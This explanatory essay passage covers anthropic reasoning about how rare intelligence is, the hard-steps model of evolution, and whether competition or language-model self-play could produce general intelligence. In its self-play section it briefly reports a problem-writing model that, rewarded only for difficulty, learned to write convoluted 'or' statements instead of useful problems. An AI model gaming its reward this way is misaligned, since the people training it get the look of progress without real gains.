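Philosophers disagree about whether the existence of humans favours the smooth path. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people exist, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people exist, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows this setup and then learns that her room number is 10 or lower.

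Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone in the rooms. Before she learns her number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails, so learning that hers is low raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

Under the self-indication assumption, her own existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. She should then start out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her low room number cancels this out, and she ends up at even odds.

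If the group of observers consists of all evolved civilisations, then under the self-sampling assumption alone, human existence does not help decide between the smooth path and extreme luck, because every civilisation in the group has evolved in either case. Other facts about Earth still count as evidence. Suppose sonar evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with civilisations, and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Finding sonar on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

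The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly supports the smooth path, which produces about 10^1000 times as many civilisations as extreme luck does. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favoured extreme luck by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the smooth path. The support is weaker for the view that intelligence evolves very easily, because observers would then usually arise earlier in a planet's history than humans did.

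Many people distrust the self-indication assumption because it draws such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. It also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if that had any chance of being true to begin with. Anyone who rejects the assumption has to look for evidence in the details of Earth's history.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved at least once, among their own ancestors. This selection effect does not guarantee that they will find clever animals on other branches of the family tree, so those animals are evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

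The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The crow and human lineages separated about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from the human one about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in some abilities.

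These cases make it unlikely that evolution needed extreme luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain. However, all these animals may have inherited a lucky feature from their common ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The ancestor's neurons may similarly have been unusually easy to build on.

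A crow's kind of intelligence may also not lead to a human's. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which plays better than any person but is hard to adapt to other tasks. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to get there may stop others from following. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

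Luck in evolution affects an estimate of compute only if it occurred at a stage engineers would have to repeat. They do not have to repeat the origin of life or of multicellular life, so luck at those stages would not make a brain harder to evolve on a computer. Luck in the evolution of the first neurons could make it harder, unless engineers copied the design of neurons from living animals.

### The hard-steps model

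The timing of events on Earth is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared late in the period when Earth can support them. On the figures Shulman and Bostrom use, this period lasts about 5.5 billion years, and at most about 1.1 billion remain. Its length depends on the sun and has no obvious connection with how long intelligence takes to evolve.

Two unrelated lengths of time rarely match. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) compares Earth's one-year orbit with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides (types of atom). Only 38 have half-lives within a factor of ten of a year. Because such matches are rare, Carter expected the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be either much shorter or much longer than the sun's lifetime. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared earlier than they did. He concluded that it was much longer,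 so most planets never produce intelligence and the few that do usually produce it late.

His model divides the path to intelligence into steps that must happen in order. A step is hard if its average waiting time, a, is much longer than the time available, T. The chance that one hard step happens in time is about T/a. For n hard steps, it is:

chance of success ≈ T^n / (n! × a1 × a2 × … × an)

The factor n!, which is 1 × 2 × … × n, appears because the steps must happen in the right order. If each step takes 50 billion years on average and 5 billion are available, the chance of completing one step is about 10%, and the chance of completing two is about 0.5%. Doubling the time doubles the first chance and quadruples the second.

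The same mathematics describes cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell. Researchers have confirmed the predicted pattern in the timing of cancers, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021).

On planets that succeed, hard steps take about the same time however hard they are. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five. A successful person might take 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The fifth lock takes 100 times as long as the third on average, but the last three times are similar because the data exclude anyone who needed more than an hour.

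On a successful planet, the average wait for each hard step is T/(n + 1), and the average time left after the last step is the same. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), therefore gives n/(n + 1) as the average fraction of the available time that has passed when intelligence appears.

The time left for life on Earth therefore gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. Hanson and colleagues assume Earth is habitable for 5.4 billion years in total, with 1.1 billion remaining, which gives 3.9 hard steps. Life began about 0.4 billion years after it became possible, and if that was a typical wait, the estimate is 12.5 steps. They take 6 as a middle value. With hundreds of hard steps, humans would almost certainly have appeared much closer to the end of the habitable period.

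These estimates depend on forecasts of Earth's climate. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) discusses a forecast of 1.86 billion more years for life on land. Using that figure for the time left lowers the estimated number of hard steps from 3.9 to about 2.3.

### From apes to humans

Very short waits are rare for hard steps. On a successful planet, the chance that a given wait is shorter than x is:

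1 − (1 − x/T)^n

With six hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the average wait is about 790 million years. The chance that a given wait is under 6 million years, the time since the split from chimpanzees, is about 1 in 150. The chance that it is under 18 million years, roughly the age of the great ape family, is still only about 2%. If a hard step turned apes into humans and could start only from an ape's brain, it happened surprisingly fast.

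The argument is weaker if other clever animals could also have taken the step. The wait for that step would then have begun when such animals first appeared, perhaps hundreds of millions of years ago, and it could easily have ended in the last 6 million years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude only that there was probably no more than one hard step since the split. Carter thought that a late advance in the human brain was one of the hard steps.

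*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* raises the further problem that a hard step may happen quickly if it competes with a faster change that leads to a dead end. Suppose some rival species usually takes over the apes' way of life within a few million years. Apes would then become human soon or not at all, so every civilisation would find that the change had happened quickly in its own history, however unlikely it was.

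The timing is therefore good evidence against a long series of lucky changes in recent human ancestors, but weaker evidence against a single lucky change.

### How rare intelligence could be

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimated how long the origins of life, complex cells, sex and human intelligence take on average, instead of assuming that these steps are hard. For each step they began with a very wide range of possible average waits, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years, and treated every factor of ten in that range as equally likely. They then updated on the dates when the steps happened, correcting for observers seeing only successful histories.

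The table shows how much probability they gave to the more hopeful possibilities before and after using the dates.

| Steps included | Success chance over 1%: before | After | Success chance over 10^-12: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 5.9% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

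The dates are strong evidence against short average waits, because evolution would then have finished much sooner. They are not evidence in the same way against enormous waits, because a planet that succeeds against odds of a trillion to one has much the same history as one that succeeds against odds of a thousand to one.

The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit of 10^10 billion years, which the researchers acknowledge is arbitrary. With three steps and a limit of about 40 billion years, there would be a one-in-ten probability that the chance of success exceeds 10%, though they consider such a low limit unrealistic. But nobody knows how long these steps normally take, so the study is better evidence that extreme rarity is possible than that it is likely.

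Finding a second, independent case of an evolutionary step would change estimates of its difficulty far more than finding that the step happened slightly earlier, because a second case would rule out extremely long average waits. Multicellular life, for example, has evolved more than 40 times. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that adding the self-indication assumption also ruled out extremely slow steps.

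Researchers have had the same debate about the origin of life. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), Spiegel and Turner concluded that life's early start is consistent with an arbitrarily low probability of life arising. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), Kipping used newer evidence that the common ancestor of all life lived 4.2 billion years ago. After allowing for the selection effect, he found odds of about 13 to 1 that life arises quickly in Earth-like conditions. His result applies only to the origin of life, so intelligence could still be rare.

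### A history without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, humans appeared late because Earth was unsuitable for them earlier. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history to date.

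They also doubt that steps which seem to have happened only once were necessarily improbable. The first species to succeed may have prevented others from succeeding, and earlier successes may have died out without leaving a trace. Most algae and all land plants inherited photosynthesis from one ancient partnership between a cell and a bacterium. An amoeba called *Paulinella* formed a similar partnership separately about 100 million years ago, and only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out more than half a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed this second partnership.

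Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires that the rise in oxygen was likely. If it was not, much of the luck was in Earth's geology instead of its biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which two late steps became possible only once oxygen levels were high. This made faster steps more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability was still on a chance of success below 10^-12.

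Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any one step could have been waiting for the right environment, but objects that this does not explain why the gaps between the steps are similar in length to one another and to the time Earth has left, a pattern the hard-steps model predicts. He also argues that if every step was likely, the sky should show signs of other civilisations, unless something very improbable still lies between humanity's present stage and visible expansion into space. Mills and colleagues answer the usual puzzle about the empty sky by saying that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of it.

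Telescopes may help to settle this. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

### More planets or more time

If Earth was lucky, a fair estimate of the search has to include failures elsewhere, most simply by dividing Earth's total by the chance of success. *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively* argues from the absence of visible expanding civilisations that a planetary system's chance of producing one is probably far below 10^-20. If we use 10^-20 as the chance of intelligence evolving, one success takes about 10^20 planets, which would raise the estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^61.

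Running one planet for longer could take much less compute. A world that has passed nine hard steps keeps them while it waits for the tenth, whereas each new planet starts from nothing. Since the chance of success grows as T^n, raising it from 10^-20 to roughly 1 means multiplying the time by:

10^(20/n)

| Hard steps (n) | Extra time needed | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
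| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 |
| 6 | about 2,000 times | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 |

With ten hard steps, the correction is only two orders of magnitude. The formula slightly underestimates the time needed, because the probability of success grows more slowly than T^n once success becomes likely. For ten equally hard steps, the full calculation gives a 50% chance of success after about 210 times as long.

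The correction is larger when the steps are unequal. If nine of the ten steps have average waits of ten times Earth's habitable period, the tenth must have an average wait of about 25,000 times that period for the overall chance to be 10^-20. The correction is then more than four orders of magnitude.

The calculation also assumes that a failed step can always happen later. Hanson and colleagues allow for steps that have only one chance to succeed. If much of the improbability comes from such a step, extra time doesn't help after a failure, and the search has to start again on another planet or in another simulation.

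The number of hard steps is uncertain too. The longer forecast for life on Earth gives an estimate of 2.3 hard steps, which makes the correction nearly nine orders of magnitude. The 10^-20 figure is based on the absence of civilisations that expand visibly through space. If most civilisations never expand this way, intelligence could be far more common than that figure suggests.

Intelligence could also be far rarer. If the universe contains unlimited planets, intelligence will arise somewhere even when the chance per planet is 10^-1000, and ten equally hard steps would then add 100 orders of magnitude to the search needed, instead of two. No finite correction is sure to be large enough, because the chance could always be smaller. Even if the extra search grew only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of planets, it would have no upper limit.

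Hanson and colleagues derive a finite rate at which expanding civilisations arise by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when they do. The self-indication assumption would also make extreme rarity very unlikely. Without such an assumption, we need evidence about the evolutionary steps themselves to limit how much Earth's single success could understate the difficulty. Octopuses and crows provide some evidence about the steps from the first nervous systems to fairly clever animals, but there is no second example of human-level intelligence.

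## Whether competition alone would produce general intelligence at larger scale

Some researchers think that artificial agents would develop general intelligence by competing with one another, given a large enough training run and a rich enough environment. In the purest version, the agents start from random weights, learn only from the results of their contests, and never see human writing. The evidence for and against this idea comes from the history of life and from experiments far smaller in scale than evolution.

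### Why competition might be enough

A lone learner has to choose between using the best method it knows and trying something else. Once it finds a method that works fairly well, it may never try another. A competitor's best method stops working when a rival learns to beat it, so the competitor has to find a new one even if it only ever pursues the highest reward it can see. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation. They point to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by self-play. It rediscovered several of human players' standard opening patterns and later dropped some of them for new variants.

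Human intelligence may have grown in a similar way. In 1976, Nicholas Humphrey proposed that human ancestors needed intelligence mainly to outmanoeuvre others in their own group. In his theory, each gain in cleverness made rivals harder to manipulate, which favoured still more cleverness, until anatomy stopped brains from growing larger. Cooperation can also keep creating new problems. For example, a village that hires watchmen to stop people overusing a shared pasture then needs someone to supervise them.

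In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues argue that maximising even a simple reward can require general intelligence if the world is complicated enough. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might eventually need to understand tides, persuade people to help and invent quarrying machines. On this view the exact reward matters little, so a reward for winning contests could work as well as any other. Rivals are part of the agent's environment, and an agent that can predict them will usually earn more reward.

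Clune (2019) adds in *AI-GAs* that this kind of process is the only one certain to work, because it has already produced the human mind. On his account, each of evolution's solutions opened up new ways to live. Gazelles made it possible to live as a cheetah, and cheetahs made it possible to live as a microbe inside one. Clune wants researchers to build algorithms that invent their own training environments in a similar way. He predicts that understanding how environments contributed to evolution would cut the necessary computation by orders of magnitude.

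Self-play experiments give some support to the idea that scale matters. GigaFlow's vehicles and the hide-and-seek agents trained by Baker and colleagues acquired some of their skills only late in very long runs. Anyone who had stopped these runs early would have underestimated what the method could do.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the thesis of *Reward is enough* almost meaninglessly vague and says the paper repeats assertions instead of giving specific evidence. The complaint has some force, because Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, which developed many abilities within Go, chess and shogi but none outside board games. They also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. If a large run failed, a supporter could still say that the world was too simple or the run too short.

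### The microbe objection

If competition and scale were enough, microbes should have become intelligent long before animals did. They appeared billions of years earlier and account for nearly all the cells that have ever lived. They now produce as many new cells in a billionth of a second as there have been individuals in the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees.

Bacteria have had plenty of competition. They poison one another, fight over food and defend themselves against viruses. Their contest with viruses produced enzymes that cut up foreign DNA and the CRISPR system, which stores fragments of a virus's DNA so that the cell's descendants can recognise that virus. These defences are impressive, but no bacterium has evolved anything like a brain.

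Supporters of competition can reply that microbes competed in ways that rarely rewarded intelligence. A bacterium is a single cell about a thousandth of a millimetre long, so it cannot have a brain, which is a network of many cells. It wins mostly by growing faster or having better chemistry, and it makes few decisions that more thinking would improve. Microbes also mostly reproduce without sex, so their enormous populations speed up adaptation far less than one would expect from the size of those populations. In very large populations, selection may also remove the surplus DNA from which complex genomes grew.

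This is a good reply, but it implies that competition alone is not enough, because intelligence would also depend on multicellular bodies, a way to combine useful mutations and an environment in which thinking is an advantage. A critic can then repeat the objection with animals that meet all these conditions. Soil contains about 10^19 mites, springtails and other arthropods. They have nervous systems, most reproduce sexually, and their ancestors have hunted and escaped one another for more than 400 million years. None has come close to human intelligence. A supporter might answer that tiny bodies and short lives limit brain size and time for learning, but that adds two more requirements.

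The microbe objection is therefore a strong argument against adding more agents to a contest that does not reward thinking, but a much weaker one against the view that competition drove the growth of intelligence in the few lineages where the other conditions were right.

### Contests that circle or finish

Competition can also continue forever without producing anything new. Suppose a population plays rock-paper-scissors, and each strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how well it does. If r, p and s are the shares playing rock, paper and scissors, the growth rates are:

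rock: s − p

paper: r − s

scissors: p − r

The three rates always add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. A population that starts with 50% rock and 25% each of the others will later have 50% paper, then 50% scissors, then 50% rock again. Running the game for a billion times as long, or with a billion times as many players, would only repeat the same cycle.

In other contests, the players eventually stop changing. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game. The result R and the expected result b in the learning rule (R − b) × ∇ log π(τ) are then both 0, so the weights stop changing. More generally, Leibo and colleagues expect competitors in a game with few strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

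Go and chess have too many possible positions to exhaust quickly, and Leibo and colleagues think that self-play in such games can keep producing new ideas, though only about the games themselves. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style agents on small boards of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Strength rose smoothly with computation until the agents played perfectly, and an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of their games. Adding one row and one column to the board raised the computation needed for perfect play about sevenfold, so a bigger game lets agents improve for longer, but only at that game.

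Leibo and colleagues accept that their mechanism may be insufficient. All animals compete, so competition alone cannot explain why only humans developed science and technology. They suggest the difference was cultural memory. People remember and teach old solutions, so each generation can build on them instead of relearning them. Larger populations also help, because a technique is less likely to vanish when one master craftsman dies.

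Clune's remedy for a finished game is a program that keeps making new ones. He and his colleagues built a system called POET, which starts with an easy obstacle course and a simulated robot that learns to cross it. The system then repeats these steps:

1. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET copies the course and changes it slightly.
2. It tests the current robots on the new course, and discards the course if every robot finds it too hard or any robot finds it too easy.
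3. It copies the best robot onto the new course, where the copy continues to learn.

Robots could also move between courses. A robot that had learned a better way of walking on one course often replaced a robot stuck with a poor one on another. The courses could differ only in how hilly they were and in the size of their gaps and obstacles, so they never required very different abilities. Clune thinks a more flexible generator could create any kind of environment, but he does not know what reward would make it create useful ones.

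All three of these accounts rely on something besides competition. Silver and colleagues assume a world as rich as the natural one, Leibo and colleagues add cultural memory, and Clune adds a generator of environments. They disagree with the sceptics partly about how hard these additions are to supply.

### Evolution inside computers

Digital evolution, in which computer programs copy themselves with errors and compete, offers a more direct test. The ecologist Thomas Ray's system Tierra, from around 1990, began with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions, whose descendants competed for memory and processor time. Shorter programs soon appeared that used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves. Then came programs that resisted these parasites and others that exploited them. Nobody had designed these strategies, but they did not lead to a steady rise in complexity.

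A later system, Avida, gives programs extra processor time for performing any of a list of logical operations. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to evolve 50 populations of 3,600 programs each. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of the populations when simpler ones also earned extra time, but in none when it was the only one rewarded. Both sets of populations were the same size, so the intermediate rewards made the difference. The researchers chose those rewards, though, and a population that can already perform every operation on the list gains no extra time by evolving others.

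Today's hardware can run far larger populations. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, describe evolution on a Cerebras chip the size of a dinner plate, with about 880,000 processors. Each processor holds its own small population and exchanges migrants with its neighbours. One run had 226.1 million agents and lasted 5 million generations, which comes to:

226.1 million × 5 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 lives

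That is over 400 times the upper limit for the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees, and the run took about ten minutes.

The agents were dummies, built to test a method of reconstructing family trees, so the run provides no evidence about whether larger populations keep inventing things. They also had too little memory to become very clever. Each processor has 48 kilobytes and held about 256 agents, which leaves under 200 bytes per agent. A network like GigaFlow's, with six million weights stored in one byte each, would fill the memory of 125 processors, so the whole chip could hold only about 7,000 such networks.

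Another of the team's projects used a similar chip to study gene variants that raise the mutation rate. These variants could spread to 99.9% of a population, even under conditions where they did not reliably become fixed. This result describes how large populations behave and does not show evolution producing a new ability. Moreno and colleagues also cite evidence that limited computation has held back digital evolution, especially experiments on how single cells form larger organisms. Insufficient scale therefore remains a plausible explanation for the lack of open-ended progress in digital evolution.

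### Language models that set their own problems

Since 2025, researchers have applied self-play to language models, usually by having one copy of a model write problems for another to solve. The problem-writer acts as a rival by keeping the tasks difficult.

In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, a single model plays both roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it sees part of this information and has to work out the rest, such as the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. Python then checks the answer. The proposer's reward for each problem is:

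1 − (share of attempts that succeed), or 0 if all or none succeed

If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the proposer earns 0.75. This favours problems that are hard but possible.

Larger coding models gained more on average, improving by 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The training problems were all about code, yet the 7-billion-weight model also improved by 15.2 points in mathematics. SPIRAL's models compete directly in text games. Playing only Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, also improved a model's mathematics results by 8.6%.

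A three-card game contains very little mathematics, so the most plausible explanation is that self-play made the models better at using abilities they had already acquired from human text. The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* refers only to the self-play stage, and its models were first trained on vast amounts of text and code. A network with random weights would produce gibberish in both roles. Every attempt would earn the same penalty, so the network would have nothing to learn from.

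In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had. They used a model with 7 billion weights to try to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One copy of the model tried to prove the statements, a second wrote easier problems related to those still unproved, and a third, the guide, scored the new problems for relevance and clarity.

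After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the problems than a version with 671 billion weights did with four attempts per problem. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Self-play can therefore take a model well beyond its initial ability. But this run depended on target problems supplied from outside, a model that could already write proofs, and Lean to check every proof without error.

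*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks without a single correct answer, such as research reports and planning. A challenger writes tasks based on Wikipedia articles, and a solver answers them by searching for information without seeing the article. A frozen copy of the starting model uses the article to write marking criteria and grades the answers. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

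| Model | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |

All three models improved in every round, but each gained least in the third. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would have stopped.

The leading language models of 2026 gained much broader skills by learning from human text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026. General skill can therefore be reached with far less than 10^41 FLOP, but because these models relied on human text, they are no test of whether competition could produce intelligence without it.

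### Why the gains often stop

Other studies found a clear plateau. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes two mathematical language models that repeatedly trained on their own answers. By the third round, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought tiny gains or losses, probably because errors in the models' answers built up. The models had no opponent, so this is only indirect evidence about competition.

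Bailey and colleagues' longer runs show more clearly how self-play breaks down when two roles learn together. When they removed the guide, the problem-writer was rewarded only for difficulty, and it eventually learned to write long, convoluted statements, most of which joined several claims with "or". Fewer than 10% of the original problems had that form. The solver got more problems to practise on but made less progress on the ones that mattered. When they also removed the link to the unproved target problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

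Freezing the problem-writer prevented this collapse, but the solver soon mastered every problem the frozen writer could produce. Kwan and colleagues found the same with a frozen challenger, which stopped helping after the first round. Both results support the central claim about autocurricula, that the source of new challenges has to improve along with the learner.

A solver can also start giving nearly the same answer each time it tries a problem, so that it either always succeeds or always fails. The problem-writer then gets no reward for any problem, and both stop learning. Bailey and colleagues saw this with one common training method and avoided it by using another.

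Limited variety is a further weakness. Yu and colleagues asked several leading models to invent 1,000 queries each and measured how many clearly different kinds they produced, using a score much like ecologists' effective number of species. The best model scored 12.0 without examples. Seeding the process with a varied set of existing instructions from outside greatly widened the range of tasks the model explored, raising the score to 29.1. The instructions themselves scored 20.0.

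Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, had a model prepare for one difficult programming problem at a time by inventing related problems. The method required only a Python interpreter, not a way to check answers to the target problem. The share of correct solutions rose by 35 percentage points, but the method failed on problems that the starting model almost never solved. They cite other work suggesting that gains from self-play without outside data are often limited in this way.

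Some methods called self-play have an even clearer limit. In SPIN, a language model learns to prefer expert answers to those of its previous version, then repeats the process with its new answers. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to imitating the experts. The process approaches an equilibrium in which the model's answers match the experts' answers, so further rounds should not be expected to make the model better than the experts.

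Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves and found that success depended on the quality of the outside check. Systems did best when they could test against formal proofs or working code, and worst when they only evaluated their own output. Self-play games have a reliable check because the rules determine who won. But that check only measures winning the game, and nobody has an equally reliable test of general intelligence.

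### Telling too little scale from the wrong ingredients

When a competition stops producing new abilities, it may need more computation or it may lack something that computation cannot replace. Bailey and colleagues tried to separate these by fitting a curve to their results:

solve rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts so far, M is the number at which the model is halfway to its ceiling, and B controls how quickly it approaches that ceiling. If the start is 0, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1, the model reaches 30% after M attempts, 54% after 9M and 59.4% after 99M. More computation will never take it to 70%, but a better method might. Adding the guide raised the estimated ceiling from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small improvement but larger than the uncertainty of about 1.1%.

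This method works for a fixed list of problems but can mislead when a run might produce a new kind of behaviour. The hide-and-seek agents took some 270 million episodes to get from their fourth stage to their fifth. Anyone fitting a curve during that gap would probably have concluded that the agents had reached their ceiling. A plateau is convincing evidence of a ceiling only if it lasts many times longer than the earlier ones, and even then a later stage remains possible.

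A more informative experiment would vary scale separately from the other training conditions. Researchers could run the same competition with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation, then repeat the series with a richer world, more independently learning agents or a way to pass knowledge between generations. At each size, they could also replace the learning opponents with frozen ones to measure how much the competition itself contributes. All the agents would have to start from random weights, because pretraining on human text would hide the effect.

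The main measurement should come from outside the game. Clune suggests judging a new environment partly by whether agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do. Researchers could apply the same test to the agents, by measuring how much faster they learn unfamiliar tasks than new networks of the same size. The possible results would point in different directions:

| Measurement | Suggests too little scale | Suggests wrong ingredients |
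|---|---|---|
| Learning speed on unfamiliar tasks | Keeps rising with each tenfold increase in computation | Levels off while agents still improve at the game |
| Matches between the latest agents and all earlier ones | The latest agents win, with new strategies still appearing | Old strategies return, and agents lose to opponents they used to beat |
| A richer world or longer memory, at equal computation | Makes little difference | Produces abilities that extra computation did not |

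Digital evolution would need a similar test with programs that have room to become complicated. Researchers could increase the population a thousandfold while keeping the memory per program and the number of generations the same, then count the new abilities that last. If the number kept rising, small populations could explain part of the earlier stagnation, but if it barely changed, population size was not the main limit.

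The effect of scale may also depend on the ingredients. Clune warns that an amount of computation that had achieved little of interest might suddenly start an open-ended process once someone found the right combination. Researchers who tested each ingredient in small runs could then reject a combination that would work in a large one, and a large run without that combination would fail too. To rule this out, they would have to repeat their largest and most expensive runs with several combinations.
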